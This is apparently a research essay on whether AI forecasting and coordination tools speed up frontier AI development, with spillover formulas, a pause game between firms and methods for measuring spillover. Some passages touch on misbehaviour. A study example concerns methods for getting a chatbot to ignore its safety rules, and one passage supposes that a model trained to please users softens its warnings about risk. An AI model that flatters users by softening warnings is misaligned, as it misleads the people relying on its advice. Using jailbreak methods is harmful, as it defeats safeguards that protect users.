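This assumes that choosing between experiments is the bottleneck. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, suggests that it is becoming one. Staff who work with the company's models come up with far more ideas than they can pursue, and Anthropic expects the question to become which experiments are worth running. But Anthropic also warns that speeding up one step moves the bottleneck elsewhere, as has already happened with human code review. If experiments take up 60% of the time behind each improvement, and choosing them better makes that part 1.5 times as fast, the total time falls to 0.4 + 0.6/1.5 =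 0.8 of what it was, so the developer works 1.25 times as fast.

The forecaster doesn't need to be very accurate to achieve this. For example, suppose it is given pairs of ideas from a pool in which 20% would work, and it picks one idea from each pair to test. Exactly one idea works in 32% of pairs, and both work in 4%. If the forecaster picks the working idea in 77% of the pairs that have exactly one, the share of tests that succeed rises from 20% to about 29% (0.04 + 0.32 × 0.77).

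### Predicting which idea wins

A language model correctly predicted which of two AI research methods would perform better 77% of the time in a test by Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), described in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. The researchers had another model extract competing methods and their results from AI conference papers, and describe each method without saying how well it did. A typical pair was two ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety rules. They paired methods only within the same paper, because different papers may run their tests differently. Each comparison used at least three benchmarks, and the winner was the method that did better on more of them. Students then checked the 1,585 test pairs against the original papers.

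At least one idea in every test pair appeared after June 2024, when the training data for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 ends. GPT-4.1 picked the winner only about 52% of the time, even with an agent that found and summarised earlier papers for it. After training on 6,000 older pairs, it reached 77%. The older GPT-3.5 reached 54% with the same training.

Wen and colleagues also gave 45 difficult pairs to 25 researchers who specialise in language models, with five judging each pair. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the system on 29 (64.4%). Counting only the researcher who turned out to be best on each topic raised the human score to 60%. The system didn't seem to rely on superficial cues. For example, attaching the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas didn't mislead it.

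The most realistic test used unpublished ideas from an earlier project, in which researchers had spent an average of 103 hours each trying out 35 new ideas, about half of them from an AI system. The predictor was right on 21 of the 33 comparisons that had a clear winner (63.6%). Tossing a coin would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is weak evidence. At 63.6% accuracy, the share of successful tests in the example above would rise only to about 24%.

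### From predictions to faster research

Predicting which research ideas will succeed is useful only if it changes what researchers get done. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small, specially trained models can match or beat frontier models at comparing ideas, but it doesn't measure how using these predictions affects a working research project.

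*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) measured how much faster an AI research agent works when a language model chooses which programs it runs. Most of the researchers work at Meta, so this is a developer's own account. The agent had 24 hours on one graphics processor for each of 20 machine-learning tasks. At each step it wrote 15 candidate programs, and the language model chose one to run after reading earlier programs and their scores. The guided agent needed just under 15 hours to match what an unguided agent achieved in 24, making it 1.61 times as fast. A version that ran five-minute trials before choosing took slightly longer to match that result but finished with a higher score.

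That speed-up probably overstates what a developer would gain, because the unguided agent chose at random, unlike human researchers. Some of the benefit also came from running quick trials rather than predicting results. In a separate test, frontier models picked the better of two programs 65–67% of the time by reasoning alone, while an agent that could run five-minute trials was right 79% of the time.

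Newer models predict experiment results better than GPT-4.1 did before its extra training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five newer models to predict the effects of 269 changes to small machine-learning programs. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time. The researchers estimate that its top-ranked idea would deliver about 70% of the gain from the best idea available. But runs were limited to 15 minutes, and the team had asked for half of the changes to be harmful, which probably made the direction easier to guess. They conclude that predictions can help set priorities but can't yet replace experiments.

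Records of past experiments seem to improve predictions about new ones more than a better model does. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, collected 2,653 experiments that would have taken a single H100 chip almost 20 years. When Claude Opus 5 ranked untested changes, the correlation between its ranking and the true one was 0.51 without records from the same setting and 0.77 with them. In one setting they compared 13 models, and the weakest model did better with records than the strongest did without them. When the predictor could choose only 24 experiments, records from the same setting improved the best result by 15.8%, and records from other settings improved it by 11.6%.

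Wang and colleagues, some of whom work at Amazon, warn that the method could speed up capability development and favour organisations with large archives. Frontier developers presumably have the largest archives. An outside forecaster trained on news has no such archive, so it would add little to developers' choice of experiments, though it might help them anticipate chip shortages or new regulations. Researchers are also building predictors specifically for AI development. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a model that predicts a program's output without running it, and *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tests whether language models can decide which training runs to keep before they finish.

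A predictor also has to improve on the developer's own staff. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn and asked its models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, compared the models' suggestions with what the researchers did. It preferred the suggestions of the best November 2025 model 51% of the time and those of the best April 2026 model 64% of the time. But at 127 moments when the researchers had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A developer that always followed the model would override many good decisions.

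### Would developers also become wiser?

Some supporters of epistemic tools doubt that the tools would speed up AI development overall. For that to happen, developers would have to get much better at building AI without getting much better at making it safe, even though safety is in their own interest. Other companies and governments that could restrain them would also have to gain little from the tools.

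The risk depends mainly on who integrates the tools best. The result could be very bad if AI developers use them far better than everyone else does, and using them neither convinces developers of the danger nor helps them with safety.

AI developers have a head start in adopting these tools. In his Forethought essay, Finnveden suggests that forecasting has spread slowly among people partly because professions are slow to change their habits. An AI company already measures almost everything it does, so it has fewer habits to change than a ministry. It also finds out within days whether advice about an experiment was good, while nobody can check a warning about AI takeover until it may be too late. Developers will therefore probably trust advice that speeds up their work before they trust advice about catastrophic risk.

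The same tools can also speed up safety research. Anthropic gave its agents an open safety problem, how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable, compared with 23% for two human researchers. However, the method didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models. If a tool speeds up safety and capability research equally, safety research keeps pace, but legislators and regulators still have less time to respond.

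Builders could also ask the tools whether further work on them does more harm than good, and stop if the answer is yes. This would be a sensible check, but it requires a long-range forecast that depends on the builders' own choices, and AI forecasters get the least practice at forecasts of that kind.

### Advice to slow down

More hopefully, good AI advisers might recognise uncontrolled AI development as dangerous and persuade people to stop it. Anthropic mentions a version of this in which models that can't work out how to make their successors safe are wise enough to halt development themselves.

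Developers have commercial reasons to train such warnings out of their models, and a model that has learned to please its users may soften them. Different models might also give different advice, leading some companies to slow down while others race ahead. Even a warning that every company believes may not be enough to slow them all down.

Suppose two firms each decide whether to continue or pause. Each values being the sole leader at 100, being level with its rival at 60, being behind at 20 and a catastrophe at 0. The table shows what each firm can expect under two forecasts of the risk:

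| Firms' choices | Moderate danger | Extreme danger |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 5% risk; 57 each | 5% risk; 57 each |
| One continues | 15% risk; 85 for that firm, 17 for its rival | 50% risk; 50 for that firm, 10 for its rival |
| Both continue | 20% risk; 48 each | 60% risk; 24 each |

If the danger is moderate, each firm does better by continuing, whether or not its rival pauses. Both therefore continue, even if they forecast the risk perfectly, and get 48 instead of the 57 they would get if both paused. If the danger is extreme, a firm does better by pausing only if its rival also pauses. A credible warning can therefore change what a firm wants to do, but the firm also needs to know that its rival will act on the same warning.

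Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, but says that a pause by one company would mostly change which company leads. It also says that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. AI advice to slow down is therefore much more likely to work if firms also have coordination tools that let them check on one another.

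Competition also weakens the argument that developers' growing wisdom would offset the acceleration. A firm benefits from choosing better experiments whatever its rivals do, but acting on a warning would often put it too far behind them unless they act too.

### Placing the tools inside AI companies

Finnveden nevertheless wants frontier developers to take an interest in epistemic tools. He recommends demonstrating the tools to them and starting projects inside the companies. Developers will have the best models first, and he especially wants their decisions to be well informed. Tools also improve when builders work closely with users. He wants people inside the companies to be working on the problem already if outside projects can no longer compete.

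In its article on automated research, Forethought similarly recommends building interest in these tools among frontier developers, governments and large funders, because strong versions may need a lot of computing power. It would prefer builders whose incentives match the public interest, but admits that few organisations have both the right incentives and enough money. As a compromise, it suggests that smaller organisations publish evaluations of the tools that richer ones build.

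The benefit depends on which decisions the tools inform. A frontier developer already has strong models and its own experiment records, so a forecasting project adds little to its choice of experiments. Its leaders have far less experience of deciding whether to release a dangerous model or predicting how a rival would respond to a proposed pause, so good advice could help them more with those judgments.

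The risk is that the company redirects the project. A forecasting team inside the company could get access to its experiment records and computing power, and managers worried about a rival would have good reason to assign the team to research. Finnveden also suggests keeping the team outside the company and having it consult the company about its needs. That makes redirection harder, but the team may not get to use the company's newest models.

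He also wants AI companies, governments and opposition parties to get powerful epistemic tools at about the same time, so that they can check one another. This would also help if the danger were extreme, because each firm would know that its rival had seen the same forecast, and a regulator that had seen it could require both to pause.

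## How large the acceleration could be, and when it is worth accepting

A forecasting project could speed up AI without anyone copying its methods or using its forecasts, if its success drew money and attention to AI in general. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think hype and investment are the only way that a tool far from core AI research, such as an automated negotiator, could make powerful AI arrive sooner. They also point out that a good project can have the opposite effect, because some of the skilled people it attracts would otherwise have worked on core AI research.

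### Money and people

Current spending supports 80,000 Hours' view that hype from these projects is trivial compared with the billions already going into AGI. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic alone has $900.9 billion of long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing. About half is due by the end of 2030, which is more than $100 billion a year. Suppose the ministry's forecaster became famous and investors responded by putting $100 million into forecasting start-ups. Even if all of it reached frontier AI research, it would equal about 0.1% of what Anthropic has committed for a single year.

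Extra money may not speed up AI development much either. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion on hand. A company with that much unspent cash isn't held back by the lack of one more investor, though he expects it to need more computing power than it has ordered so far.

Skilled people are harder to get. OpenAI's British subsidiary employed an average of 110 people in 2025 and spent £258 million on them, mostly on salaries and share awards (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). At that rate, 300 tool builders would cost about £700 million a year. Few charities could afford to hire them away, but a developer loses a valuable employee whenever one leaves to build an AI mediator.

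Suppose a project has ten staff and a tenth of its work spills over into general AI progress. It then advances frontier AI as much as one extra researcher would. If one of the ten would otherwise have worked on capabilities at a frontier developer, the two effects cancel, and if two would have, the project slows AI down slightly. But the developer will hire replacements, so losing those researchers slows it less than this calculation implies. Many people who want to build these tools already worry about AI risk and would otherwise have done safety research, so the project may take more from safety research than from capabilities research.

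Developers' staffing decisions can easily outweigh all this. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), when Anthropic postponed the main training run of its next model in November 2026, it moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security, with more than 100 further staff to follow. Most tool projects will never employ that many people.

### An estimate in days

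The direct effect, in which the work itself helps AI research, is easier to put into numbers:

days brought forward = 365 × λ × s × (r/R) × T

- *r* is the number of people building decision-making tools.
- *s* is the share of their work that spills over into general AI progress.
- *R* is the number of people doing frontier research.
- λ (lambda) is how strongly progress responds to effort. If λ is 0.5, 1% more effort makes progress 0.5% faster.
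- *T* is how many years the work lasts.

Suppose 300 people build tools for three years, a tenth of their work spills over, 10,000 people do frontier research, and λ is 0.5. The spillover is equivalent to adding 30 researchers, or 0.3% of the total. That makes progress 0.15% faster, so the field gains about 1.6 days over three years. If all their work spilled over, it would gain about 16 days. A single ten-person project would account for about 80 minutes of the 1.6 days.

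These inputs are illustrative, and public sources support only rough estimates of them. The figure of 300 is based on 80,000 Hours' wish for a few hundred people in the field. Mint's figures allow a rough check of *R*. Anthropic earned $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and $6.6 million per employee over twelve months, which implies more than 5,000 employees. But that total includes every role at one company, and nobody publishes a count of researchers across all frontier developers.

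Headcount also understates how much work developers now do. OpenAI's research organisation runs 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*. If each agent-workday counted as a full day of research, 10,000 people would do the work of 41,000 and the estimate would fall to 0.4 days. But if tool builders use agents at the same rate, the ratio r/R doesn't change and the estimate stays at 1.6 days.

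Some evidence supports a λ below 1. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that its researchers are writing more code and running more experiments, but that overall progress probably won't increase as much because research has many other bottlenecks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. If Anthropic uses agents as heavily as OpenAI does, and an agent's day is worth as much as a person's, then 4.1 times the work produced about twice the progress, which implies a λ of 0.49. If an agent's day is worth only half as much, λ is about 0.74. Mixing figures from two companies is crude, but it suggests that 0.5 is a reasonable guess.

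| Change to the inputs | Days brought forward |
|---|---|
| None | 1.6 |
| 1% of the work spills over | 0.16 |
| All of it spills over | 16 |
| λ is 0.74 | 2.4 |
| 5,000 frontier researchers | 3.3 |
| 1,000 tool builders | 5.5 |
| Half spills over, λ is 1 and there are 5,000 frontier researchers | 33 |

The spillover share, *s*, matters most because it is the most uncertain input. Few people would put λ outside the range from 0.2 to 1, but *s* could plausibly be 1% or 50%. The formula also treats a tool builder as equal to a frontier researcher, who has far more computing power, so it probably overstates the effect of an ordinary project.

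For comparison, Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it was putting off a major training run by at least six weeks. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates this. The 1.6 days of acceleration from 300 people working for three years could therefore undo more than half of what Anthropic's delay gained. This makes the 1.6 days harder to dismiss, although it also shows that the six-week delay achieved little.

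An early gain of 1.6 days could shrink over time, depending on why AI research speeds up. If it speeds up because AI systems improve, everything after the gain happens 1.6 days sooner. If it speeds up because companies add chips and staff on a fixed schedule, the gain shrinks, because once the field moves twice as fast, it covers 1.6 days' worth of today's progress in 0.8 days.

### One method can outweigh hundreds of projects

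Spillover varies widely between projects, but the formula spreads it evenly over everyone's work. Most projects contribute almost nothing to general AI progress, while a very few might produce a method that every developer adopts. A method that saves the whole field a month speeds up AI progress as much as about 550 ordinary ten-person projects.

Suppose the 300 builders form 30 projects, and each has a 1% chance of finding such a method. There is a 74% chance that none does, in which case the estimate of 1.6 days is about right. But the expected acceleration from these rare methods is 9 days (30 projects × 0.01 × 30 days), more than five times the effect of all the ordinary work. Someone who looked at a typical set of projects would conclude that the risk was negligible, and would usually be right, but would miss the rare cases that account for most of the expected harm.

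Nobody knows whether 1% is the right order of magnitude. The dispute over learning from human feedback shows that well-informed people can disagree about the effect of even a famous method. But a funder can act without knowing the exact probability. Halving the spillover from 29 ordinary projects would prevent less than a day of acceleration, while keeping one month-saving method out of circulation would prevent up to 30 days. It therefore makes sense to spend most of the effort on spotting the unusual project.

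### If someone else would have built it

How much time a new method saves the field depends on how long it would have taken someone else to find it. Suppose a new training method makes frontier research 2% faster. It saves about 1.8 days if a developer would have invented it three months later anyway, and nearly 15 days if nobody would have found it for two years.

By the same reasoning, the good a tool can do is also limited. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt call this problem swamping and describe several ways it can happen. Companies may already be pursuing the best opportunities. If a charity funds a tool, the market may invest less in it, so the tool ends up about as developed as it would have been without the charity. Automation may later make the same work so cheap that anyone can repeat it. The work can also become irrelevant, as earlier translation software did when deep learning arrived.

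They don't think these problems rule out useful work. The market may take a year or two to catch up, and an early lead can last longer by attracting further work. They suggest choosing tools that the market neglects, or work that will be slow to automate because it depends on people. For example, 80,000 Hours says financial traders will pay for forecasting, but there is much less commercial pressure to predict other things or help people reason about ethics.

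When others would soon do the same work, a tool's benefit and its harm can shrink by different amounts. The ministry's forecaster might have no commercial rival for two years, because health ministries are slow customers, while a frontier developer might have come up with its training method within three months. The public then gets two years of benefit, and the developer gets a three-month head start. The reverse could be true of a forecaster for currency traders. A competitor might launch a similar product within three months, but if nobody else was trying the training method, developers could gain two years from it. A builder therefore has to ask how soon someone else would have made the tool and, separately, how soon someone else would have found the method.

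Some advice for avoiding swamping makes spillover worse. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest building high-quality datasets rather than scaffolds for a particular model, because datasets stay useful when the underlying models change. That also means a frontier developer can keep using the datasets.

### Earlier tools against lost time

When a tool brings powerful AI forward, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest comparing the expected benefit of having the tool earlier with how much better prepared the world would have been if AI had arrived later. They expect some tools to be worth building however much someone dislikes shorter timelines. They also expect the world to lose more by going without such tools as AI applications come to drive more of what happens.

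Suppose delaying powerful AI by a year would lower the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points. Losing 1.6 days then raises that chance by about 0.009 points. In return, the 300 builders get negotiation and verification tools working six months early. If a safety agreement would lower the chance of catastrophe by 1 point, the work breaks even when the tools have a 0.9% chance of leading to one during those six months.

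The table gives the break-even probability for other assumptions:

| Value of a year's delay | 1.6 days lost | 16 days lost | 30 days lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 0.05% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 2 points | 0.9% | 9% | 16% |
| 10 points | 4.5% | 45% | 82% |

With an acceleration of 1.6 days, even someone who puts a very high value on delay should accept the work if they think the tools have at least about a 1-in-20 chance of producing the agreement. At 30 days, the same person should oppose the work unless the tools are very likely to produce the agreement. A fact checker that nobody uses in an important decision fails the test at any level of spillover, because it has no benefit to outweigh the harm.

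Another approach is to put a dollar value on each day. The forum discussion *How would you estimate the value of delaying AGI by 1 day* considers paying $0.5 billion to postpone misaligned AI by a day. At that price, 1.6 days costs about $820 million, or roughly $900,000 per year of work for each of the 300 people. Many tool projects would struggle to show benefits that large. But the price is hypothetical, and a donor who could buy days at that price would soon run out of money.

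### What a delay is worth

Everything in the table depends on the value of a year's delay, and there is little research on that value. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) notes that researchers have put a lot of effort into predicting when powerful AI will arrive, but apparently much less into working out when its arrival would be best.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers use the time to make their models safer. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when an open letter called for one of at least six months, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. The heads of OpenAI,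 SpaceX and Google DeepMind supported his call, according to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* in The Indian Express.

If Amodei is right, a day is worth more now than it was three years ago, and may be worth even more just before AI becomes dangerous. That counts against a method that speeds up the whole field today, because it brings dangerous AI sooner without adding time to study the most capable models.

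In November, Amodei proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later models. Anthropic will start with 14 days. In Lifland's model, 14-day waits throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months.

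Lifland thinks even the longer waits are far too short. He believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate an international agreement. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) likens the 14-day offer to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

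Even someone with Lifland's view could have reason to accept some acceleration from coordination tools. If a verification system raised the chance of a five-year slowdown by a tenth of a percentage point, it would add 1.8 days on average, more than the 1.6 days lost to acceleration from all 300 builders. Both sides are measured in time, so the comparison doesn't require putting a value on a day, but it does assume that better tools would help. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that, after Amodei's September essay, Donald Trump rejected a slowdown and China's leadership dismissed the idea as Cold War strategy. A mediator can't do much for governments that don't want an agreement, though a way to catch cheating could make an agreement more attractive to them.

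A lost day also matters more when there is less time. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes what safety researchers could do with different amounts of time. With strong international cooperation, they might have ten years, and losing 1.6 days would hardly matter. If they had to rely on one company's lead over its rivals, they might have two to nine months. If the spillover helped rivals catch up, 1.6 days could be nearly 3% of a two-month lead.

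Others think delay is often harmful. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) might prevent most of those deaths. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 if superintelligence went well. Launching it immediately would then raise their life expectancy if the risk *x* of killing everyone satisfied

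(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. When he allows for safety research that reduces the risk over time, some waiting often becomes worthwhile, but usually only a few years. He would like developers to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

This conclusion depends on whose lives count. If people have 40 years left on average, each year of waiting gives them roughly a 2.5% chance of dying before the benefits arrive. If safety work lowers the risk from AI by 1 percentage point a year, waiting does people alive today more harm than good. But someone who cares mainly about whether humanity has a future would compare that 1 point with the yearly risk of extinction from other causes, which might be 0.1%, and choose to wait. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* makes this second kind of comparison and finds that even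 then, accepting an AI risk of a few percent can be rational.

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only people alive today and leaves the effect on future generations for later work. In the forum discussion of the same title, one critic expected people to quote the paper as support for acceleration in general. The reply was that the paper's stance is only one component of a plausible moral view. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper's position abhorrent in present circumstances. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on* disputes the opposite assumption, that reducing existential risk matters so much that the harm that delay does to living people is negligible. A reader who accepts Bostrom's figures and counts only living people could treat a small acceleration as a benefit in itself, without needing a tool's benefits to justify it.

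Delay may also help only up to a point. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* defines short timelines as fully automated AI research by the end of 2027. The forum version, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, estimates that the future would be worth 30–50% more on medium timelines than on short ones, and 55–90% more on medium timelines than on long ones. Very fast progress makes it easier for a small group to seize power, while very slow progress gives authoritarian governments more influence. The estimates exclude the risk of AI takeover, which extra time can still reduce. They suggest that we can't calculate the value of one day's delay by dividing the value of a long delay by its number of days.

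### Many small accelerations

A weakness of the argument that a project is tiny beside the billions going into AI is that almost everyone in AI can make it. If 100 fields the size of this one each brought powerful AI forward by 1.6 days, together they would bring it forward by more than five months. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt count it as an advantage that people can speed up a useful technology without anyone's agreement, but this also means that nobody keeps track of the total acceleration.

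Anthropic defends its existence with a similar argument. The company believes it can move its competitors towards safer practices, and can do so best when it leads. Amodei admits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that being ahead "also accelerates the field". A sceptic could say that most people in the current race had a good reason to speed up a little.

The objection works against the claim that small effects don't matter, but it is weaker against a comparison of benefit and harm. If the good from each of the 100 fields outweighs the harm from its 1.6 days of acceleration, their combined good outweighs the harm from all five months, as long as each day does about the same harm. That might not hold, because losing one day barely shortens a two-month safety lead, but losing sixty eliminates it. Builders should therefore judge the harm of losing a day as if many other people were also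 using up days.

They are also likely to overestimate how much good their own tool will do. A funder could allow for both problems by requiring the expected benefit to be five times the estimated harm. In the break-even case above, that raises the required chance of an agreement from 0.9% to 4.5%.

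## How to assess spillover before building

A funder who wants a project's benefits to be five times its harm needs to estimate the harm before the work starts, when there is no tool to test and nobody has reused its methods. The funder can still estimate spillover, or something close to it, in several ways. The quickest takes an afternoon with published test scores, while a full review with outside experts can last as long as the project.

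### Correlation with general capability

A builder can begin by checking whether models that are more capable overall are also better at the tool's task. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) developed a simple procedure for this in *Safetywashing*. They suspected that many AI safety tests mostly measure general capability, which would let developers present ordinary progress as progress on safety.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 general tests, including maths problems, medical exams and common-sense questions, and put the tests on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the 12 scores on which the models differ most. This one number captured about 71% of the variation in the scores, so they used it as each model's capability score. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by their results on a safety test, and calculated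 the Spearman correlation between the two rankings:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in general capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 at fact checking. Four models' ranks differ by one place, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. ρ ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones.

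Ren and colleagues count any correlation below 0.4 as low. For comparison, they note that scores on the maths sections of two American college admission tests have a correlation of 0.815. The general AI tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. In the table, a higher score on each test means a safer model.

| What the test measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.812 |
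| Answering graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 0.777 |
| Brier score on exam questions | 0.955 |
| Calibration error on exam questions | 0.201 |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.668 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.875 |

The two calibration results use accuracy on the same exam in place of the capability score. TruthfulQA is a standard test of truthfulness, but its ranking of models matches the ranking by general capability as closely as the two admission tests match each other. The last row is concerning because more capable models nearly always had more knowledge that could help someone make a weapon.

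The difference between the two calibration results matters to anyone building a forecaster. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence, and another is right 90% of the time and always states 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09 (lower is better), because the Brier score also penalises uncertainty that is accurately stated. A team that compares different models by Brier score is therefore mostly measuring accuracy. Ren and colleagues accept the Brier score for comparing calibration methods on the same model, but recommend calibration error for comparing different models.

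The best-known evidence on forecasting comes from *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that avoids leaked answers by asking only about events that haven't happened yet. Every two weeks it issues 1,000 questions from prediction markets and from data series such as conflict records and share prices. Across the 17 models tested, a model's Brier score had a correlation of −0.68 with its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and −0.67 with the logarithm of the computation used in training. A lower Brier score is better, so models with higher ratings or more training computation tended to forecast better.

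*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) reports a similar figure for newer models. Across 23 models on the ForecastBench leaderboard, the rank correlation between forecasting accuracy and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, was 0.68. Forecasting accuracy is thus about as closely correlated with general capability as ordinary capability tests are with one another, though the studies used different models and measures.

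They also built a test in which knowing the news doesn't help. They ran the strategy game Freeciv to turn 60, gave models a report on the state of each civilisation, and asked questions such as whether one would have more than 25 cities at turn 240. Among 31 models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, the correlation between forecasting performance and general capability was 0.63 for forecasts 30 turns ahead. It dropped to 0.29 at 150 turns ahead, which could be chance with so few models, and rose again to 0.56 at 210. Across all horizons it was 0.48. So forecasting is linked to general capability, but the strength of the link depends heavily on the questions.

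These correlations don't show that work on forecasting makes models more capable in general, because extra computation in training tends to improve nearly every score. In image recognition, for example, models that classify images more accurately also tend to be better at noticing unusual images, but some methods improve the detection of unusual images with hardly any effect on classification accuracy (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*).

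A low correlation doesn't prove that a project is safe either. Calibration error is only weakly related to a model's accuracy, but a developer can use well-calibrated confidence to pick the best of many answers. Correlations are also measured per task, so a team that trains a new forecasting model gets the same figure as a team that designs an interface for one.

A high correlation is a reason to expect less value from building the tool. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to spend less effort on properties that will probably improve as models get bigger. If ordinary progress will soon give the ministry a better forecaster anyway, a project to train one has less benefit to weigh against its spillover.

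### Training a model and its twin

A team has to train a model on forecasting and test its other abilities to find out whether the work raises general capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that safety researchers measure a method's effect on its safety goal and, separately, on typical measures of general capability. More cautious researchers can aim for a method that leaves general capability almost unchanged.

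The team needs to compare the project copy with a twin, a second copy of the same model that gets the same amount of training on neutral material. Comparing it with the original model isn't enough, because almost any extra training can teach a model to follow a test's format. For the ministry's forecaster, the project copy could learn to predict events from news articles, while the twin learns to answer questions about what the same articles say. Both copies then get used to reading news and giving short answers, but only the project copy practises forecasting.

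The team should fix the tests before it sees any results. They need to cover the target task, general tasks such as science and programming, and any dangerous capability that the project might plausibly strengthen. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Test | Before training | Twin | Project copy | Project copy minus twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 30.0% | 32.0% | 44.0% | +12.0 points |
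| General tasks | 50.0% | 51.0% | 51.5% | +0.5 points |
| Predicting the effects of interventions | 40.0% | 40.0% | 43.0% | +3.0 points |

The ratio of general gain to target gain is 0.5/12, or about 0.04. Without the twin, the team would have calculated 1.5/14, or about 0.11, and attributed improvements from practice with the format to forecasting. The last row, which covers predicting the effects of interventions, has a ratio of 0.25. A team that looked only at general tasks would have missed this spillover, even though it affects the skill a planner most needs.

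Lee and colleagues found a way to score that skill by copying a saved game of Freeciv, changing one thing and letting the altered game continue. In their trials they switched a civilisation's government to a republic or gave it 500 extra gold. All nine models they examined forecast more accurately, on average, when told about the change. But the task is hard. Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.169 on ordinary questions and 0.165 with a meaningless condition added, but 0.360 when the condition was a real change of government. The researchers describe these trials as demonstrations, and a model could learn how Freeciv works without learning anything about health policy.

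A difference of 0.5 points is also very hard to measure. Suppose that on 20% of the questions, only one of the two copies gets the right answer. Luck would typically shift the gap between their scores by about 3 points on a test with 200 questions, and by about 0.45 points on one with 10,000. Even if the longer test showed a gap of 0.5 points, the true difference could easily be anywhere from −0.4 to 1.4 points.

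Training adds more noise, because two runs on the same data rarely produce identical models. If the general gap varied by about 1 point from one pair of runs to the next, the average of four pairs would still have a typical error of 0.5 points. Halving that error would take 16 pairs. A pair the size of the OpenForecaster run would use about 2,000 hours of chip time. At $2.50 an hour, one pair would cost $5,000 and 16 pairs would cost $80,000. Most teams will therefore be able to rule out a large general gain, but not a small one.

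Another problem with the ratio is that a point on one test isn't worth the same as a point on another. Suppose the models now in use typically differ by 12 points on the forecasting test and by 5 on the general ones. Dividing the project's gains by those differences gives 1 on its target and 0.1 on general tasks, so the ratio becomes 0.1 instead of 0.04. Neither figure is the correct one, and the ratio is useful mainly for comparing projects measured on the same tests. It shouldn't be used as the share of work that spills over when estimating days lost, because that share depends on what frontier developers do with the work, which no test of a small model can measure.

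Results from a small model may also not hold for a large one, a limitation shared by the existing transfer experiments. The team can get some warning by repeating the test at several sizes. If the general gain rises from 0.2 points with 1 billion weights to 0.5 with 4 billion and 0.9 with 14 billion, the method warrants more caution than the average gain alone would. A gain that shrinks as models grow is mildly reassuring, though the trend could still change at a hundred times the size.

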